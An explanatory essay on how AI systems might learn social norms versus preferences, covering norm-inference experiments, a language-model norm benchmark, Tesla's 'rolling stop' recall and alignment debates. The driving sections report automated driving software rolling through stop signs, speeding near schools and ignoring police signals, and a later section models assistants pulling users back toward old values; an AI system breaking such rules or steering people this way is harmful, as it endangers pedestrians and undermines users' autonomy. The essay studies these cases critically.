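Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with new ones that knew no rules, to test whether the rules would last. A ban on eating too many apples lasted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But duties such as cleaning the river died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

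In a final experiment, three agents started without any shared rules. They tried out possible rules, took one another's behaviour as evidence, and gradually came to agree. Many of the rules they settled on, such as not moving while facing east, had no use. Each agent followed such a rule because it believed the others did, not because it wanted the rule for its own sake. An observer who explained their behaviour by rewards alone might conclude that they disliked walking east.

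### Dislike or prohibition?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner is given the other agents' preferences. Every apple is worth 1 to every agent, so a detour can only be a mistake or a sign of a rule. Someone observing real people would also have to consider that they might not like the apples.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rule forbids taking apples from a certain plot. Every visitor avoids the apples if there is a rule, but only the one in five who dislikes them does so if there isn't. Suppose also that nobody makes mistakes and that visitors' tastes are independent. Each visitor who avoids the apples then multiplies the odds of a rule by 1/0.2 = 5.

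| Visitors seen avoiding the apples | Probability of a rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 97% |

Watching one visitor a hundred times would leave the probability at 21 per cent, because a person who dislikes the apples avoids them just as reliably as one who obeys a rule. Watching more people helps because a single rule would explain all their detours, while without one each of them would have to dislike the apples separately.

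But tastes are often not independent. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the apples on this plot are so sour that everyone avoids them. After four visitors, a rule and sour apples each have a probability of about 49 per cent, and seeing a thousand more visitors would not make either more likely than the other. Seeing whether the owner eats the apples would help, since the rule applies only to other people. So would offering a visitor one of the apples somewhere else.

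A visitor might also be kind and leave the apples for the owner. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats each agent's reward as a combination of what it wants for itself and how altruistic it is, and estimates both from the behaviour of several groups. An observer could distinguish kindness from a rule by watching what visitors do when the owner has more apples than she can eat. A kind visitor would then have little reason to leave them, but a rule might still forbid taking them.

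Other recent methods do not consider shared rules. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer how much weight each agent gives to a set of named values. In one of their two simulations, drivers choose routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. If the drivers avoided a street because of an unwritten local rule, the method would have to attribute this to the weights they give the values.

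### Would the method notice a convention?

The agents in the orchard infer a rule when others seem to act against their own interests. Following a convention usually doesn't require that. Suppose agents who meet on a narrow path always step to the right, which is no harder for them than stepping left, and we add "step to the right" to the list of possible rules.

The learner will detect a rule about which way to step if it thinks that agents without the rule would step left or right with equal probability. With a penalty of 1 for breaking the rule, an agent steps right 73 per cent of the time, so each step to the right multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.73/0.5 = 1.46. The learner is more than 95 per cent sure after 16 such steps, whereas it needs only ten detours round an apple. Detours are stronger evidence because the agent sacrifices something, but the method needs only behaviour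 that is more regular than we would expect from the agents' interests.

However, the learner would wrongly infer that agents dislike stepping left in itself, and so predict that they will keep right even on an empty path. Agents who only want to avoid collisions would walk wherever they liked there.

Now suppose the learner already knows that the agents dislike collisions and expect one another to step right. It would then predict that they step right even without a rule, so seeing them do it hardly changes the odds that a rule exists. This learner would understand the convention, but only because we told it what the agents expect.

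Customs raise a similar problem. A learner whose reward function includes a dislike of cold can explain why people wear coats in winter without inferring a rule. If the reward function left out the cold, coats would appear to add weight for no benefit, and the learner might infer a rule about wearing them.

The method also cannot distinguish a social norm from a moral one, because the single number *c*ᵢ covers every reason for minding a breach, as *k* does in Bicchieri's utility function.

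### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

An earlier study, *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020), tried to measure how much a person's choices depend on her own values and how much on a norm. It used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.

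The players were simulated, with settings chosen so that their behaviour roughly matched 5,950 demands and replies by real people. Each proposer's demand was

*wV* + (1 − *w*)*N*,

where *V* is the demand that best fits its own balance between wealth and fairness, *N* is the demand it takes to be normal, and *w* is the weight it gives to its own values. It set *N* halfway between the lowest demand it had seen rejected and the highest it had seen accepted.

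An observer can learn little about a proposer from a single demand. Suppose a proposer has had a demand of 600 accepted and one of 700 rejected, so *N* is 650, and it now demands 620. Its *V* could be 590 with a *w* of 0.5, or 530 with a *w* of 0.25. If the responder rejects the 620, *N* falls to 610. A proposer with the first pair of values will then demand 600 and one with the second will demand 590, so the observer can tell them apart.

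Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues searched for every combination of values and weight that fitted a proposer's demands. With four rounds or fewer, an average of 69 combinations fitted. After ten rounds, only 57 per cent of proposers had a single best combination.

The researchers then tried two ways to narrow down the results. In one, the learner took over as responder and chose its replies to change what the proposer thought was normal. This raised the share with a single best combination to 87 per cent and took about eight extra rounds. In the other, the learner asked what the proposer would have demanded if an earlier reply had been different, which raised the share to 84 per cent with about two questions. When the learner could set *N* directly, the share reached 97 per cent.

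These questions resemble Bicchieri's counterfactual test, and they worked well partly because simulated proposers always answer correctly. The learner also had the exact formula behind the demands, which nobody has for real people. And *N* may not represent a norm. A proposer who demands less after a rejection may think she asked for too much, or may just want to avoid another rejection.

### Rules without a purpose

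In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield had already considered what a learner should make of rules that seem to have no purpose. They call a rule "silly" if following it gives no direct material benefit to anyone else, but stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours a day or more making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although a cold arrow seems to work as well. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A system that used inverse reinforcement learning to work out what makes a good arrow might leave out the smoke and use any feathers, which would break the group's rules. The best evidence that these are rules is that the Awá mock the one man who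 makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its important ones. They simulated groups of 100 agents that benefited from staying only if more than half of the members were willing to punish offenders. When members suddenly became unsure how many punishers there were, groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow survived better, because their members had more chances to see who would punish. When punishers had become a minority, such groups broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules only burdened them.

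In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar idea with agents that learned to forage for berries. One of 24 kinds was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to work, so agents did not learn to avoid it by themselves. They did better when eating it turned them a different colour and other agents earned a reward for punishing them. When the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, agents ate even fewer poisonous ones, probably because they had more practice at punishing and being punished. This taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training.

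These agents did not have to infer any rules, because the simulation marked the offenders. But they show how enforcement can mislead an observer, since someone who watched the trained agents avoid both berries could not tell which was poisonous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system which treats every enforced rule as equally important will make bad compromises when people cannot follow all of them. For example, it may relax a rule about speeding as readily as one about dress.

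### Learning from other people's punishments

More recently, researchers have tested whether language models can learn such rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews earlier methods, some of which distinguish between norms that merely emerge from behaviour and norms that a group explicitly reinforces. This distinction is close to Cialdini's between descriptive and injunctive norms.

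In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make reinforcement the defining feature of a norm. They place a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or post office with five to nine other agents. The group has one hidden rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Agents are physically able to break the rule, but any that do get a red cross for one step. The 50 rules are arbitrary, so that a model cannot rely on what it has read about real manners. For the same reason, *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 invented rules, including a requirement to write more than 400 words.

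The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, then must complete new tasks without breaking it. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models tested, did so in 55.3 per cent of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the second best, in 44.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7 per cent of trials, so its main difficulty was inferring the rule rather than following it.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. It then saw others make 173 such moves without punishment, but changed that conclusion only when it was punished itself.

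The learner in the orchard, by contrast, got all its evidence from what others did. Its task was easier in one respect, because the right rules were already on its list, whereas the language models had to generate the rule themselves. Li and colleagues also trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Training raised its success rate on new rules from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

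The models did better at telling an enforced rule from a shared habit. Li and colleagues took the eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished them for breaking. The model never mistook the habit for the rule and still succeeded every time with six of the eight rules.

Punishment is useful evidence because it can reveal a rule that people follow without giving anything up, which we might miss if we looked only for sacrifices. But a rule that everyone obeys may produce no punishments. In Riyadh, for example, a husband who expected his neighbours to disapprove could keep his wife at home without ever finding out whether they would. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by ensuring that at least one of the other agents broke the rule.

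## Rolling through stop signs: what driving software should copy

Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs and never get a ticket, so someone who only watched the traffic might not realise they were breaking a rule. In October 2020 Tesla programmed some of its cars to roll through stop signs too.

The feature, which Tesla called "rolling stop", worked at all-way stops, which are junctions where every approaching road has a stop sign. Tesla later described it in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could enter the junction at 0.1 to 5.6 mph without first stopping, provided that:

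- the driver had enabled the feature
- the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- it had a good enough view as it approached
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. Drivers enabled the feature by choosing a profile named "Average" or "Assertive", as The Drive reported.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall the 53,822 cars that had the software. It removed the feature with an update that it began sending to the cars in February, so no owner had to visit a garage. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

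Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that there had been "no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that NHTSA replied by pointing to the federal law against selling vehicles with defects. Musk's defence depends on the car noticing everyone nearby. At 5.6 mph, the car covers 2.5 metres every second, so it has little time to correct a mistake.

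### Learning from human drivers

Tesla had designed the rolling stop deliberately, but its later software could learn it without being programmed to do so. In August 2023 Musk demonstrated a version that had learned from videos of people driving and, he said, contained no line of code for stopping at stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes how the car slowed at one stop sign and drove over the painted line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's autopilot software team, said that only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

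The 0.5 per cent is Tesla's own figure, and Kothari does not report how slow a car had to be to count as stopped. But if the figure is right, software that copied people would stop fully at one sign in 200, and a company looking for 10,000 examples of full stops would have to search about two million recordings.

Other developers also avoid copying the typical driver. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model learns from a human recording at a stop sign only if the driver stopped completely. In other cases, it learns from a hand-written rule that aims to stop the car half a metre before the line. The simulator in *TerraZero* (2026) uses no human examples and penalises cars that don't slow down for long enough at a stop sign.

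Without such examples or penalties, software may not learn to stop at all. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a system that learned by driving among copies of itself, with no human data and no reward for yielding at stop lines. In tests of 63 scenarios where two cars were about to collide, the stop line changed who gave way in only one. The system did learn to give way to pedestrians who were already moving, and did so in 85 per cent of cases. It seems to have learned to avoid collisions, but not that a stop line gives other people priority.

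### Investigations and recalls

Regulators continued to find problems. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) lists "not coming to a complete stop" among the faults. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most involved cars that went through red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland.

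*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that self-driving cars break traffic laws mainly because most of their models learn driving from data and never learn the law explicitly. That could explain rolling stops. It explains the incidents NHTSA describes less well, because people rarely drive into oncoming traffic on purpose, and a cluster of incidents at one junction suggests that the software was misreading something there. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Tesla with its driver assistance switched on did this in New Jersey, but we can't tell why the car ran the sign.

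Driverless taxis have also had trouble with traffic rules. In July 2025 a safety driver in a Tesla robotaxi had to intervene at a railway crossing, according to a passenger quoted in Fortune (2025). In October 2026 NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit near schools. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records the allegation but no finding.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the usual rules. Driving software therefore has to recognise both what a sign means and who can override it.

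### Four guides to one stop sign

A company could have its software follow what most drivers do, what most people think drivers should do, what the law requires, or what people want from a junction. Suppose nearly every driver rolls through a particular stop sign, day and night. Most residents think drivers should stop during the day but don't need to at night. The law requires a full stop, as it does in most US states. Everyone wants to get through quickly without anyone getting hurt, so a stop is worth the delay only when something blocks the view.

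| What the software follows | Day, clear view | Night, clear view | Night, blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What most drivers do** | Roll | Roll | Roll |
| **What most think drivers should do** | Stop | Roll | Roll |
| **What the law requires** | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| **What people want from the junction** | Roll | Roll | Stop |

Every row is different, and recordings of traffic would supply only the top one. To fill in the others, the company would have to ask the residents, read the law, and find out what people hope to gain or avoid at the junction.

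The bottom row is the hardest to get right, because it depends on small risks. Suppose a full stop adds three seconds to a driver's trip, and a pedestrian who is killed loses 32 years of life, or about a billion seconds. If we count everyone's seconds equally, rolling is worthwhile only if it kills someone less than once in about 330 million crossings. A driver can't learn from experience whether her risk is that low. If she believes it is zero, she will roll however much she values other people's lives, so we learn little from her rolling about how she would trade their safety against her time.

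She may also have several reasons for rolling. If she only wants to save time, rolling is a custom. If she does it because other drivers do, it is a descriptive norm. She might even think that everyone, including her, ought to stop.

### The case for preferences

AI researchers disagree about which of these an AI system should ultimately serve. Many would say it should serve people's preferences, as long as it infers them with care for the context. On this view, stop signs matter because of what they do for people, and a system that took this into account would recognize when a sign mattered most.

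Such a system could also handle situations that nobody had shown it. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never seen the stranger near one, because he can infer this from the stranger's wish to stay healthy. Similarly, driving software that modeled why people obey signs might infer that the car should wait for a police officer even when the light is green.

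A junction serves many people, so their preferences have to be combined somehow. The usual argument for adding them up relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain before they criticise it. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system must then maximise a weighted sum,

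*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where *U*ᵢ measures how good an outcome is for person *i*. The theorem does not supply the weights, which determine how many seconds of drivers' time are worth a given risk to a pedestrian. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that we can compare benefits to different people on a single scale without some further moral argument.

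### The case for norms

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2019 for teaching systems to infer and follow human norms. He suggested that to avoid a catastrophe, a system mainly needs to know what not to do. People could then keep control and go on improving their systems without first working out everything they value. He also thought norms would be easier to learn than values, since people learn them routinely. For example, someone who hires a cleaner doesn't have to tell them not to break the vases.

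Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and these preferences change over time and from one setting to another. The researchers would instead hold each system to standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. Cars, for example, "should follow the rules of the road". They argue that developers already do something similar with chatbots. The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy.

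They also argue that no company has much incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, and that one that tried would concentrate a great deal of power. But companies and the public can agree on limits that leave them all better off. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress*, likewise compare moral progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, since people with different values can live side by side.

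Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, we use the terms they would have agreed to, or give each group its own system if that does others little harm. Separate systems might work for choosing music, but not at a junction, where one driver's choice puts other people at risk.

### Rules as stored agreements

A rule can also fail in a case its writers did not foresee. For example, a robot that never entered a home uninvited would leave someone inside a burning flat. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, try to specify when a system should set aside a rule. They treat rules as stored results of earlier bargains, which save the effort of working out again what everyone would accept.

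One way to measure how good an agreement is for everyone is to multiply together each side's gain over what it would get without the agreement. Suppose a habit of rolling through stop signs gives drivers a gain of 6 and pedestrians a gain of 1, while a habit of stopping gives each group 3. Rolling through has the higher sum, 7 to 6, but stopping has the higher product, 9 to 6, because a small gain for either side lowers the product.

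The system then subtracts a penalty for the effort of reaching its decision. Say the penalty is 0 for following the rule and 2 for simulating a bargain. At an ordinary stop sign, both methods lead the car to stop, which is worth 9, so the rule scores 9 and the simulation scores 7. But if stopping would block an ambulance, the rule might score only 3 and the simulation 8 − 2 = 6, so simulating a bargain would be better.

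These numbers are invented, and a real car would have to estimate people's gains. That would take a good deal of information about their preferences, even though the car's purpose was to keep to an agreement. The hard part is that the car would also have to detect that a case was unusual before analyzing it.

### Bad norms and borrowed preferences

Norms can be unjust or out of date, and people may uphold them by mistake, as the husbands in Riyadh did when they overestimated their neighbours' disapproval of working wives. A system that enforced whatever norm it found there would have helped to keep women at home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many norms are oppressive, and argue that systems should follow standards that those affected could not reasonably reject, rather than whatever people do or enforce. That would rule out the Saudi norm if women had a real say, but a system could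 then no longer learn the right standards just by observing a society.

Even a system that accepts existing norms has trouble learning them by observation. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that norms come out of complicated negotiations, and that people's behavior contains much, but not all, of the information about them. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that researchers often leave it unclear which normative concept they mean and whose views should count. Anagnou and Salge add that before norms can serve as a target, researchers need a way to classify the ones that language models develop among themselves.

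Relying on preferences does not easily solve the problem, because the preferences a system infers from behaviour also reflect the norms behind that behaviour. A system that learned from the same husbands' choices could mistake their wish to avoid gossip for an objection to women working. A defender of preferences can answer that a better system would also model what the husbands believed about their neighbours.

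That system would still have to decide whether to serve the husbands' wish to avoid gossip or their private support for women's work. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several levels and that it is unclear which should count. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a similar question, whether an AI should help a man get cigarettes if he smokes only because he believes it is harmless. The same difficulty arises with a driver who rolls through a stop sign because she wrongly thinks she would notice any cyclist. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that systems should serve what people aspire to on reflection, since their current preferences often lead societies into trouble. That might help with the driver, who would presumably rather know about the cyclist, but people can also disagree after reflection.

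### Systems that hold people back

A system can also change the values it is trying to learn. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values and, by acting on them, pulls her back towards her earlier values.

We can work out the effect for one user if we leave out her friends and random changes of mind. Suppose the values that best suit her circumstances move by *v* at each step, and she closes a share *w* of the gap between her own values and those. The assistant closes a share *λ* of the gap between its picture of her and her current values, and it pulls her values back toward that picture by a share *α* of the same gap.

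1. Once things settle down, everything moves by *v* per step. The assistant therefore trails her by *v*/*λ*.
2. It pulls her back by *αv*/*λ* at each step.
3. To keep moving at *v*, she has to learn enough to make up for this as well. Her own gap is therefore *v*(1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w*.

If *v* is 0.01 and both *w* and *λ* are 0.1, she trails her circumstances by 0.1 without the assistant. With the assistant and an *α* of 0.2, she trails by 0.3. If the assistant never updates, the gap keeps growing.

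The model assumes that assistants pull people back in this way and that one set of values suits a person's circumstances best, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect. But it shows that even a system with an accurate record of someone's preferences could slow a change she would otherwise make. A fixed list of norms could do the same. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government, policy and computer science quoted in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, says that human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium", and that AI systems must adapt as people do.

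### What the car should do

The two positions overlap. People who favour norms need to know what those affected want to tell a fair standard from an oppressive one. Those who favour preferences have to count what pedestrians want from drivers, and much of what pedestrians want is for drivers to follow the rules. The two sides still disagree about whether a system should set a rule aside whenever its own estimate of people's preferences conflicts with the rule.

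Driving software has good reason to keep to the rule at stop signs. The owners who chose "Assertive" had agreed to the rolling stop, but the people crossing in front of their cars had not. Pedestrians can also plan more easily around cars that always stop than around cars that stop only when their software calculates that they should. And a software error could affect tens of thousands of cars at once, whereas a careless driver makes mistakes in only one.

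A city can replace a pointless stop sign even if cars are required to follow the law. Residents who would rather have traffic roll through can ask the city for a yield sign instead, and pedestrians can object before anything changes.
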